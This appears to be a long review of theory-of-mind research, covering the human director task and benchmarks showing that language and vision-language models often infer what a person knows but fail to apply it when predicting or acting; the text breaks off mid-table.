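In *The director task*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) argues that success or failure on the task doesn't show whether a listener is thinking about the director's mind. A listener could succeed just by filtering out the blocked slots, as in Seghi's two-route model. A listener who does think about the director could still fail, because the grid demands a lot of executive control, the ability to hold back a tempting response and keep to a goal. She notes that when Krauss and Glucksberg tested adults in 1977 with an older communication game, in which a screen separated the partners, the adults found it trivially easy and made almost no errors.

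Listeners in a director task must also assume that the director knows only about what she can see from her side. In ordinary conversation, though, people know about more than they can see. A colleague across the desk, for example, may ask for a stapler in a closed drawer because she put it there. Rubio-Fernández therefore thinks that a listener who considers an object hidden from the director isn't necessarily failing to use theory of mind.

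Her evidence comes from the experiment in which listeners heard needless colour words and began to suspect that the director could see into the blocked cell. Directors and listeners were both ordinary participants, so the directors were not following a script. All 21 listeners clicked the correct object every time. Of the five who did not become suspicious, one noticed the extra words but thought the director was just being helpful. The other four noticed nothing and reported trying to ignore the grey cell. By the usual measures those four would count as "model perspective-takers", although they paid the least attention to what the director knew.

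This experiment provides good evidence that listeners with perfect scores can be using different strategies. The evidence that some listeners merely filter is weak, since it comes from four people describing their own strategy. The questionnaire also asked listeners directly whether they had suspected that the director could see the cell. That question could have prompted the suspicion after the fact, though the listeners who reported it could give examples of the trials that had made them suspicious. Because nobody made an error in a grid of four cells, the experiment cannot show that attention explains the errors in a grid of 16.

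The main reply comes from the rule condition. Ignoring grey slots also requires selective attention, yet people do it better than they follow a director, so attention alone doesn't account for the extra errors. Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) complicated this reply by replacing the director with a picture of a camera. Both autistic and non-autistic adults did about as well with the camera as with the human figure. Santiesteban and colleagues concluded that participants were working out which slots faced the other side of the grid, a spatial problem that doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind and that doesn't arise under the grey-slot rule.

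Rubio-Fernández answers that a drawn director has no more of a mind than a camera, so participants had no reason to treat the two differently. This is a fair criticism of the computer versions, including those of Dumontheil and Wang. It applies less to the experiments by Keysar and colleagues, whose director was a live person. After their first experiment, they offered the 20 listeners money to guess whether their partner was a confederate, and only two guessed that he was. Yet listeners had reached for the hidden object on more than a fifth of the critical trials. The computer version without a worked example produced far more errors, but it also imposed a time limit and counted first clicks, so the drawn director may not explain the difference.

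### What listeners expect of speakers

Listeners' errors may also stem from the director's script. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares listeners who heard scripted instructions with listeners whose directors could choose their own words. The scripted instructions were less informative than what people naturally said in the same position, and listeners made fewer errors when directors spoke freely.

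On this account, listeners expect directors to be as careful as Hawkins's speakers were when curtains hid part of the grid. If the blocked slots might contain other candles, a considerate director would say something like "the small red candle", so scripted instructions that omit the extra detail mislead the listener. The errors would result from a reasonable expectation about how another person will behave, and forming that expectation uses theory of mind.

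Keysar and colleagues had already accepted part of this defence. They suggested that an egocentric strategy saves effort and seldom does harm, because speakers usually tailor what they say to their listeners and correct misunderstandings. The disagreement is partly about whether to call the result a limitation or a sensible way to save effort. The defence also does not easily explain some features of the original experiment. The director's photograph showed the blocked slots as blocked, so the listener could tell that nothing in them was part of the game and that the director had little reason to describe objects more fully. Expecting the director to speak carefully explains why a listener might not bother with her perspective, but she still could not have meant the hidden candle.

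Wang's worked example is consistent with both views. It may have made listeners apply knowledge they were neglecting, or it may have shown them that this director would not provide the extra detail they expected, so they had to work out the meaning themselves. Either way, listeners already had the relevant ability and started using it after the example.

### Partners and circumstances that change use

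If listeners divide the effort of understanding with a partner, their beliefs about that partner should matter. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, tested this with partners presented as either humans or computers. No objects were hidden in their task. A partner sitting across a table asked for, say, "the stapler on the right" when there were two staplers, and the listener had to decide whose right was meant. Either choice was legitimate, so the task measured whether listeners thought they or their partner should adapt to the other's perspective.

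Listeners adapted less when they believed their partner was a computer. With "left" and "right", 81% of those who believed their partner was human and 89% of those who believed it was a computer consistently interpreted the words from their own side of the table. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though an analysis of individual trials found an effect of the partner. With "front" and "back", which people find easier to tell apart, the figures were 8% and 31%. Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011) had earlier found the opposite, with more listeners adopting the partner's view when they believed the partner was a computer. Loy and Demberg suggest that people used to make allowances for computers but now expect computers to adapt to them.

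To test that explanation, they ran a third experiment in which every partner was a computer. Some listeners saw an old-fashioned start-up screen and heard a crude synthetic voice, while others used software that looked and sounded modern. All the listeners were over 35, chosen because they might remember outdated software. Only 53 of the 138 listeners with the basic computer (38%) consistently used their own view, compared with 88 of the 146 with the modern one (60%). This is better evidence than the comparison with 2011, because the two groups did the same task in the same month. But the crude voice was also harder to understand, and the effort of following it may have made people think harder about what the partner meant.

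People who give instructions to robots show a similar but less consistent change. Loy and Demberg describe early studies in which people almost always spoke from the robot's point of view and occasionally stood up to face the same way as the robot. Later results are mixed, and in several studies people now make less allowance for a robot than for a human. If users treat assistants the same way, they will leave more for the assistant to work out, and an assistant that relies on its user to be explicit will make more mistakes than a human listener who does the same.

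Keysar and colleagues also found in 1998 that distracted listeners tend to disregard common ground, and Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) concluded from two later experiments that using theory of mind to interpret behaviour takes effortful attention. Rubio-Fernández accepts that their listeners needed attention to do the director task but objects to the general conclusion, because Lin and colleagues tested no other kind of communication. The Chicago lab's papers also report that people are more egocentric with friends than with strangers, and that Chinese participants were more sensitive to the speaker's perspective than Americans were. Wu, Barr and colleagues (2013) attribute the cultural difference to how people correct an interpretation, much as Epley and colleagues explain the difference between adults and children. However, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that Taiwanese and British adults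 had the same biases.

### Whether people compute others' views automatically

The director task requires listeners to use another person's view, whereas the dot-perspective task tests whether people work out that view even when they don't need it. Samson and colleagues (2010) showed participants a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure facing one wall. Participants were slower and less accurate at judging how many dots they themselves could see when the figure could see a different number. Samson and colleagues took this as evidence that people rapidly and involuntarily compute what others see.

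Heyes (2014) objected that the figure might only be directing attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would, even though nobody thinks an arrow can see. Experiments that replaced the figure with an arrow have found similar interference, which supports her objection but does not prove that people process figures and arrows in the same way. O'Grady and colleagues take a middle position, that people adopt another person's perspective without being told to, but not automatically.

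Findings also differ on which parts of the process need executive control. Qureshi, Apperly and Samson (2010) had people do a second task at the same time and concluded that executive control is necessary for choosing between the two views but not for calculating the other person's. A later study by Qureshi and colleagues found that it underlies both.

Resolving this dispute would not settle what happens in the director task. Even if people automatically register that the director cannot see the smallest candle, that completes only the inference, the first of the four steps, and they could still reach for the candle. The worked example reduced errors without making the director's view easier to work out, so most of the errors it removed must have arisen after the inference.

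### How large the gap is

Comparing Wang's groups with and without the full example gives the best measure of the gap between ability and use. Their error rates differed by 50 percentage points in the first experiment and 29 in the second. Neither figure applies to all experiments. Listeners with live directors made errors on about a fifth of critical trials without any worked example, and listeners are less tempted by a hidden object that fits the words no better than the correct one. Listeners also vary widely. In the first experiment, those without the example had an average error rate of 56% with a standard deviation of 34 points, so the average describes few of them well.

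These experiments also leave a gap in the evidence about ability, because neither Keysar and colleagues (2000) nor Wang and colleagues asked listeners, at the moment of a critical instruction, what the director could see. They relied on practice and explanation to establish this knowledge. That is persuasive for a listener who hid the object a few minutes earlier, but a momentary lapse in knowing would look the same as a failure to use what one knows. Asking listeners what the director could see on every trial would separate the two, but it would also remind them to think about the director. Researchers could instead ask a separate group, or ask only on the last trial, after the listener has chosen.

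In Wang's first experiment, people chose correctly about 95% of the time or about 44% of the time, depending on how the experimenter had explained one sentence about a torch. The university, pictures and recorded instructions were the same in both cases. Comparisons with other listeners, human or artificial, therefore depend on which human score one uses.

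## Written tests of what models infer and what they apply

Wang's listeners knew what the director could see and still clicked on the wrong torch. Researchers have looked for a similar gap in language models using short written stories, starting with false-belief stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews the mixed results. Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman found that models made mistakes after small changes to the stories that people would presumably find trivial. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to use them to decide what to do.

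Many of these stories state outright that a character "does not notice" something, so a model can answer by matching words. Most are also followed only by questions about what the character believes. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed *SimpleToM* to avoid both problems, and it includes questions about what follows from a character's ignorance.

### How SimpleToM works

SimpleToM has 1,147 two-sentence stories. The first sentence gives a fact that the main character is unlikely to know. The second describes what the character does, without words like "see" or "notice". One story begins "The can of Pringles has moldy chips in it". Mary then picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model gets three questions, each with two possible answers.

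1. *Awareness.* Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She isn't, because she can't see into a closed can.
2. *Behaviour.* Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know there is anything to report.
3. *Judgment.* Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

The awareness question tests inference, the first of the four steps between a clue and the right action. The other two questions also require the model to consult what it has inferred and apply it. The remaining step, retention, hardly matters in a story this short.

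Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories about ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden faults, opaque containers and locked devices. Three people judged whether each story's key fact was unusual, whether the character was unlikely to notice it, and whether one of the two actions fitted a character who was unaware of the fact and the other a character who knew it. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if nobody answered "no" to any of these questions.

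### High scores on awareness, low scores on its consequences

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, asking each question separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of them, with the approximate date of each version. Guessing would give a score of 50%, and the margin of error is under three percentage points.

| Model | Date | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
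| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.5 preview (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
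| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware, yet it predicted the wrong behaviour in more than a third of the stories. A model answering at random would score near 50%, so scores far below that are especially informative. GPT-4o called the character's behaviour unreasonable about 85% of the time, as a reader might if they assumed the character knew everything in the story.

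Later models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o1-preview outscored both o1 and GPT-5 on behaviour and judgment. All three are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering. Setting o1 to a higher reasoning effort raised its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

Models predicted behaviour better in stories about healthcare than in other stories. In one healthcare story, a therapist promotes a cream to an athlete without mentioning that it contains a banned substance. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more alert to such topics. But models that correctly predicted the athlete would buy the cream then called the purchase unreasonable.

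Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three smaller models from 2024 and 2025. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment, compared with 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for a version of the same model in Gu and colleagues' study. The gap between awareness and behaviour appears in both studies, but judgment scores can evidently vary widely with the model version or with how researchers pose and score the questions. Neither study includes a leading model released in 2026, so these scores don't show whether the gap persists in the strongest current systems.

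### What closes the gap

Gu and colleagues gave three models several kinds of help. A reminder placed the awareness question and the model's own answer to it before the next question. Two other kinds were hints in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of a conversation. The general hint asked the model to consider everyone's mental state, and the specific hint also asked it to think about what each person is or is not aware of. The researchers also had models reason step by step, with or without the specific hint.

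In the table, the first figure is the behaviour score and the second is the judgment score.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| General hint in system prompt | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
| Specific hint in system prompt | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
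| Step-by-step reasoning with specific hint | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder of own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Reminder, reasoning and specific hint | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The reminder closed about 72% of GPT-4o's gap between awareness and behaviour, 79% of Llama's and 97% of Claude's. It added no facts about the story beyond those the model had already given when asked. This suggests that most of the wrong predictions occurred because the models did not take the character's ignorance into account. The specific hint also supports this explanation, since it raised behaviour scores by 19 to 25 points without giving any answer about the character.

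Step-by-step reasoning can overlook what a character doesn't know. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that contains a venomous snake. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it noted the snake, concluded that "the neighbor's primary concern would likely be safety", and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When given the specific hint, it noted that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and predicted that the neighbour would offer to help.

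Reminding the models of their own earlier answers was not enough for two of the three to judge behavior accurately. GPT-4o scored only 42.2% on judgment with this reminder, but 86.7% when it reasoned about the person's awareness before answering. It may have required the intermediate steps to get from "Mary doesn't know" to "so her choice made sense". Or the prompt to consider awareness may have changed how it interpreted the question.

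Saxena and colleagues found a similar benefit for Llama 3.1 8B. A reminder raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and combining the reminder with a brief adjustment of some of the model's numbers on a solved example raised the score to 69.7%. Showing the model a solved example without a reminder or any adjustment raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The researchers caution that such gains show a model can do better than its unaided score, but don't prove it already had all the necessary knowledge.

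In the folder test, the specific hint corresponds to the remark that users may not have seen every file, and the reminder corresponds to a direct question about what the user knows. Researchers have also tested whether asking such a question changes a vision-language model's later choice in director tasks.

### Stating what a character does not know

A simpler-looking remedy is SimToM, in which the model first rewrites the story without the events that the character missed, then answers from the shortened version. This resembles the filtering account of human listeners. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) propose keeping the whole story and having the model write down what the character knows and does not know before it works out an answer.

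They first tested the idea by inserting the missing knowledge themselves. Before each event that a character had not witnessed, they added a phrase saying that the character did not know about it. Models did substantially better on questions about false beliefs and no worse on questions about true ones. The second result matters because a model that treated everyone as ignorant could get the false-belief questions right but would get the true-belief questions wrong.

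In the full method, the model has to work out the missing knowledge for itself. On FANToM, a set of questions about conversations that people leave and rejoin, GPT-4o answered 52.5% of false-belief questions correctly without help, 79.6% with SimToM and 91.5% with PICTURE. PICTURE also helped smaller models from 2024 and 2025. On BigToM, a set of everyday stories, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 61.3% without help, 74.3% with SimToM and 95.0% with PICTURE.

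Filtering seems to fail because models delete the wrong information. In one story, Liam enters a yard where a radish is in a crate, then leaves before Owen moves the radish to a bottle. Using SimToM, GPT-3.5 deleted the sentence saying the radish was in the crate, although Liam had been there, and answered that Liam would look in the bottle. Jeon and Lee checked 50 false-belief questions by hand. With SimToM, the model wrongly treated known events as unknown in 30% of them and unknown events as known in 18%. With PICTURE, the figures were 6% and 2%.

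When Jeon and Lee also had the model write out the missing knowledge and then delete the unknown events, GPT-3.5's score on the FANToM false-belief questions fell from 58.1% to 34.6%. An assistant has another reason to keep the full record. If it discards the January file to interpret "oldest", it can no longer ask whether the user meant that file. It can still ask if it keeps the file and notes that the user hasn't seen it.

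PICTURE still depends on the model getting the character's knowledge right. Jeon and Lee examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and found that it had misdescribed the character's perspective in 80% of them, often because it failed to track the order of events. PICTURE is also an instruction, so its success is not evidence that models use a character's perspective without being told to.

### Other explanations for the scores

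Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact, so the correct answers are always that the character doesn't know it, will carry on as normal, and is being reasonable. A model that treated everyone as ignorant would score 100% without tracking anyone's knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on the awareness questions, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model's high score may reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than an understanding of the stories.

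Gu and colleagues defend the design on the ground that a story about an informed character can't show whether a model used the character's knowledge or only the facts. That is true of a single story, but a matched pair, like the two versions of the folder test, would detect both a model that used only the facts and one that always assumed ignorance. The lack of such pairs matters most for the scores with help, because a hint to think about what people are "not aware of" could just make a model more likely to assume ignorance. It matters less for the unaided scores, since a model that always assumed ignorance would not have failed the behaviour question.

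A separate weakness of the judgment question is that "reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given that the chips were mouldy. The wording encourages the second reading by saying that Mary paid for the chips *and did not report the mould*, as though she had considered reporting it. GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that Saxena and colleagues tested, scored only 3.1% on judgment. A model that gives the same wrong answer 97% of the time may well be using the second reading consistently.

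Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, including asking whether the choice was wrong, and no score exceeded 30%. But the alternative questions they list all keep the contrast with the action Mary didn't take, and none asks for a judgment in light of what she knew. These results therefore rule out sensitivity to small changes of phrasing, but not the possibility that the models judged her choice by all the facts rather than by what she knew. The specific hint may have raised judgment scores partly by making clear that the question was about a choice based on her knowledge.

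Some of the stories also have debatable answers. In one, a man has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker who can't see it invites him to a volleyball tournament. It is supposed to be reasonable for the coworker to expect him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning with the specific hint, noted that the coworker might not know about the bite, but objected to taking anyone's enthusiasm for granted, as some people would.

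The behaviour question is better evidence of a failure to apply knowledge, because what Mary does next depends on what she knows, whichever standpoint the reader takes. A reader could still expect the mould to matter later in the story, and so guess that Mary will somehow find out about it, but people don't seem to read the stories that way. Gu and colleagues collected human answers to all three questions for 50 stories, five from each kind of situation. People were accurate on all three types, and their accuracy fell much less from awareness to behaviour and judgment than the models' did.

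With only 50 human answers per question type, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the sample cannot measure a small gap in human scores precisely. It also overstates how easy the behaviour question is for people in general, because annotators had already filtered out stories whose actions did not fit. The annotators did not check anything about judgment, so the human judgment scores are more useful. They indicate that people usually interpret "reasonable" as intended.

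If models instead default to the standpoint of someone who knows everything, they may be reasoning correctly about a different question from the one intended. An assistant with the same default would still be a problem because it would delete January.

### Predicting other people and adapting to them

Mary never asks the model for anything. The person asking the question supplies the fact about the mould, so the model has no information that this person lacks. In the folder example, the person giving the instruction lacks the information. SimpleToM contains no ambiguous instructions of this kind.

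Gu and colleagues imagine a case closer to an assistant's work. An assistant has read that a restaurant's burgers contain a growth hormone. Its user, an athlete named Matt, eats there regularly and doesn't know about the hormone. If the assistant assumes he knows, it will predict that he'll refuse the burger, so it won't warn him. This hypothetical case shows how a wrong prediction about a user could lead to a bad action.

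A correct prediction might not lead to a good action either. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. SimpleToM's behaviour question is still a literal test by this definition, because the model only predicts what Mary will do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this distinction a "knowing-doing gap".

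Riemer and colleagues measured both abilities in repeated games. In the simplest, a model played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They scored the model's predictions of its partner's moves, and measured its own play by regret, the points it missed by not playing perfectly:

regret = Σ (reward from the best possible move − reward from the move made)

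Against a partner who always plays Rock, the best move is Paper. A player who chooses at random wins, draws and loses equally often, and so averages 0 points and a regret of 1 per round.

Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat predicted its partner's move correctly 92.1% of the time, but its regret was 0.857 per round, not much better than random play. If it had played the best reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.119. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B predicted 96.7% of moves correctly and had a regret of 0.542. A simple learning program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.083.

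The researchers elicited predictions and moves with separate prompts, so a model might have chosen its move without using a prediction. They therefore put the prediction into the prompt for the move, much as Gu's reminder put the awareness answer before the next question. This helped, but left a large gap. When they then told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. In these games, models often failed to apply relevant information even when they were given it.

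These failures may have little to do with understanding other people. The partners had no false beliefs and had all the information the model had. A model that loses to a partner who always plays Rock may have trouble using a table of payoffs or a long history of moves, and Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over long contexts. Interpreting a single instruction about a three-file folder requires neither a payoff table nor a long history.

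DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had a regret of only 0.074 against partners who never changed their move, slightly better than the simple learning program. Yet when asked to predict those moves, it was right just 63.7% of the time. Its regret in the same game rose to 0.906 against partners whose moves depended on its own earlier ones.

A model could therefore answer questions about its partner well but play badly, or answer them poorly but play well. An assistant might likewise delete the March file and then give a muddled account of what the user knows. Predictions may be enough when a person makes the decision, as Riemer and colleagues acknowledge, but an assistant with permission to delete files has to be tested on which file it deletes.

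## Director tasks given to vision-language models

Director tasks are closer to the folder example than to the story of Mary and her Pringles, because they score what the listener does for someone who knows less. In 2026 researchers reported three experiments in which vision-language models played the listener, with error rates ranging from almost zero to 100%. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from the prompt, including whether it contains the visibility question, "what can the director see?"

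### Level 1 and Level 2 in the director task

A director task can require Level 1 or Level 2 perspective-taking. The listener uses Level 1 to work out that a partition hides a block from the director, which only requires following her line of sight. Working out that a block on the listener's left is on the director's right takes Level 2, because the listener has to mentally rotate the scene. Children manage Level 1 earlier than Level 2. Adults make Level 1 judgments quickly, but their Level 2 judgments slow down as the angle between the two viewpoints grows.

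Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, tested four OpenAI models on both levels, using pictures, drawn from above, of a person in a room with a number or letter on the floor. The Level 1 question was whether the person could see the symbol, and the Level 2 question was which symbol the person saw. o3 answered about 77% of Level 1 questions correctly, whatever the angle between the person's viewpoint and its own. On Level 2, it scored 60% when the two viewpoints were close and 72% when they were nearly opposite, but only 33% to 37% in between.

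Prunty and colleagues suspect that o3 used a shortcut. A model can turn a 6 into a 9 whenever someone stands opposite and still be unable to handle a quarter turn. But some of the errors may come from misreading the picture, since o3 correctly named the colour of the wall in front of the person only 72% of the time, even with an arrow marking the person's line of sight.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports weak Level 2 perspective-taking across 103 models. Each model had to say how a string of characters looked to a monkey in the picture, and most answers gave the string as it appeared from the camera's position.

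These Level 2 failures have little bearing on the folder example, since an assistant doesn't have to imagine a file listing from another angle to work out that the user has never seen the January report. The relevant trials are those in which the listener must disregard an object that the director can't see. These are Level 1 on the usual definition, because all the listener needs to know about the director's view is which objects are in it. Prunty and colleagues also call them Level 2, because the listener has to suppress its own view.

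### Hidden competitors in a grid of sixteen cells

In Prunty and colleagues' director task, the director stands behind a four-by-four grid and asks for an object, such as the smallest star. Some cells have opaque backs, so the director can't see into them. The model answers with a cell label like C2. A program generated 8,000 grids, each as a picture and as a text table that marks the opaque-backed cells with the word "BLOCKED".

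All four models could write out reasoning before answering. The versions date from July 2024 to April 2025, so none is current.

The main analysis covers only instructions that used a position word (topmost, bottommost, leftmost or rightmost) from the director's point of view. On these trials, hidden competitors cut o3's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.37 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.13. However, "leftmost" and "rightmost" also require the listener to swap left and right, so these scores mix the two levels. A second analysis excludes instructions with "leftmost" or "rightmost" and adds ones that used a size word or no comparison.

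| Model | Position words, no hidden competitor | Position words, hidden competitor | Without left and right, no hidden competitor | Without left and right, hidden competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The second analysis better shows whether models disregard what the speaker can't see, because it excludes instructions that require swapping left and right. GPT-4o mini scored 0.10 even without a hidden competitor, mostly because it swapped left and right correctly on fewer than 1% of the trials that required it. With those trials excluded, hidden competitors lower its score substantially. For o3, the estimated loss from hidden competitors falls from 60 points to 39, which is still large.

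The loss also depends on how well the hidden object fits the director's words, at least for the two reasoning models. When she gave a plain description such as "red book", a hidden red book fitted no better than the visible one, and o3 scored 0.72. When she used a size word, a hidden object could fit better than the right one, and o3 scored 0.54. Human listeners show a similar contrast between the glass and candle designs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, doing worse with plain descriptions than with size words.

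Misreading the pictures explains only part of the models' errors. Averaged over the four models, hidden competitors lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.29 with pictures, and from 0.95 to 0.42 with text that listed every object and every blocked cell.

The background instructions also make it hard to argue that the director might have known about the hidden objects. Prunty and colleagues print two versions. In one, the user wants "a specific item for them that they can see". In the other, the user has never seen the grid before and doesn't know where anything is. Both versions give the model a reason to rule out the hidden object.

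Prunty and colleagues didn't ask the models which cells the director could see into, so the experiment can't show which step failed. The researchers also scored every wrong cell the same, whether or not it held a hidden object.

### Separate questions about seeing and moving

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Moonshot and Alibaba on 12 computer-drawn scenes. Each scene shows three blocks on a table, each with its own letter and colour, and a director on the far side. A partition hides one block from her. If it hides the large block and she asks the model to move the largest one, the right choice is the medium block, the largest she can see.

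Each scene came with three separate prompts:

1. *Visibility alone.* Which blocks can the director see?
2. *Action alone.* Which block should the model move, given what the director said?
3. *Visibility, then action.* The visibility question again, followed by the question about which block to move.

The models answered with colour words. Zhang and colleagues describe the plain action prompt as a test without chain of thought. They ran each prompt three times and took the majority result. The table shows how many of the 12 scenes each model got right.

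| Model | Visibility alone | Action alone | Visibility in the combined prompt | Action in the combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
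| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

A model that picked among the three blocks at random would get about four scenes right, so a score of zero means that the model was biased towards the wrong block. The models chose the block hidden from the director in 77.8% of cases. Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct choices with the action prompt, so the 12.0% average does not represent any single model's performance.

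In separate prompts, the models score 71.3% on visibility and 12.0% on the action, a gap of 59.3 percentage points. Asking the visibility question before the action raises the action score from 12.0% to 59.3%, an improvement of about 47 points. The gap and the improved score are both 59.3 by coincidence.

That improvement is also uneven. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, although it got the visibility question right in 8 of the combined prompts. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0 and got worse at the visibility question, falling from 10 to 3. Kimi K2.6 got only 5 visibility questions right, so it is a poor example of a model that can identify what the director sees but fails to use that information.

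#### What the control scenes rule out

Zhang and colleagues tested seven of the models on two more sets of scenes, leaving out Kimi and Qwen because they were slow. In one set, they removed the partition so that the director could see every block. In the other, they kept the partition but moved the director to the model's side of the table. In both, the right answer became the largest or smallest block in the model's own view. All seven models chose the right letter in all 12 scenes of both sets, except that Grok 4.3 missed one in the second set. The models could evidently find the largest block and follow the instruction.

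With a fourth block added, six of the seven models scored the same on the action prompt, and Grok 4.3 rose from 0 to 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having too many objects to track doesn't explain the failure. The visibility question helped less consistently, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct choices after it fell from 10 to 5.

A model that always takes the largest block it can see would pass both the control without a partition and the one with the director alongside. The controls therefore rule out trouble with the picture or the word "largest", but they don't explain why the models disregarded the director's view in the original scenes. The models may not have considered it, or they may have taken "the largest block" to mean the largest one on the table, whoever could see it.

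Gemini 3.0 Pro's results are more informative because they form the matched pair that the folder test requires. In every scene without the visibility question, it chose the medium block when the partition hid the large one from the director, and the large block when she could see it. This rules out that it was simply ignoring the director or avoiding the largest block, though a model that filtered out whatever lay behind a partition could make the same choices.

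The Claude models may use such a rule to answer the visibility question. When the director was on the model's side, the partition hid nothing from her, but Claude Opus 4.7 got only 7 of 12 visibility questions right, compared with all 12 when there was no partition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model still treated the partition as blocking her view. A model may therefore answer a visibility question correctly by detecting a partition, without working out the director's line of sight.

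Colour names add a smaller uncertainty, because models tended to call blue blocks cyan and the scoring counted that as wrong. Every model got two of the 12 control scenes wrong for this reason, so Zhang and colleagues scored the control scenes by letter. Some of the errors on the visibility question may have the same cause.

### Prompts that differ only in the visibility question

The combined prompt helped on average, but asking what the director sees before asking for a choice could itself change the choice. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility. Three of the six researchers had also worked on the earlier study.

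They drew 160 scenes with three or four numbered cubes, a partition and a director facing the model. The partition always hides the largest cube from her. Each cube's edges are at least 1.2 times as long as those of the next smaller one, so the sizes are easy to tell apart. The prompt explains that the director can see a block only when nothing stands in the way, and that the model can see every block. It doesn't mention what the director knows. Then come two questions:

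- "Which numbered blocks can the director see?"
- "The director says 'move the largest block' to you. Which number will you move?"

As a baseline, Guo and colleagues used the same prompt without the visibility question and the space for its answer. They gave each prompt to each model five times per scene, for 800 replies, with reasoning set to medium. If the models choose the hidden block more often with the visibility question than without it, the question must be the cause. This pair of prompts is the study's main contribution to method, because any test in which a model reports before it acts can use the same baseline.

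The table shows the percentage of replies in which each model chose the hidden block. The last column gives the results when the prompt also included a sentence about what the director knows. For the GPT models, those results come from a separate run.

| Model | Without the visibility question | With it | Change in points | With it, plus the sentence about the director's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
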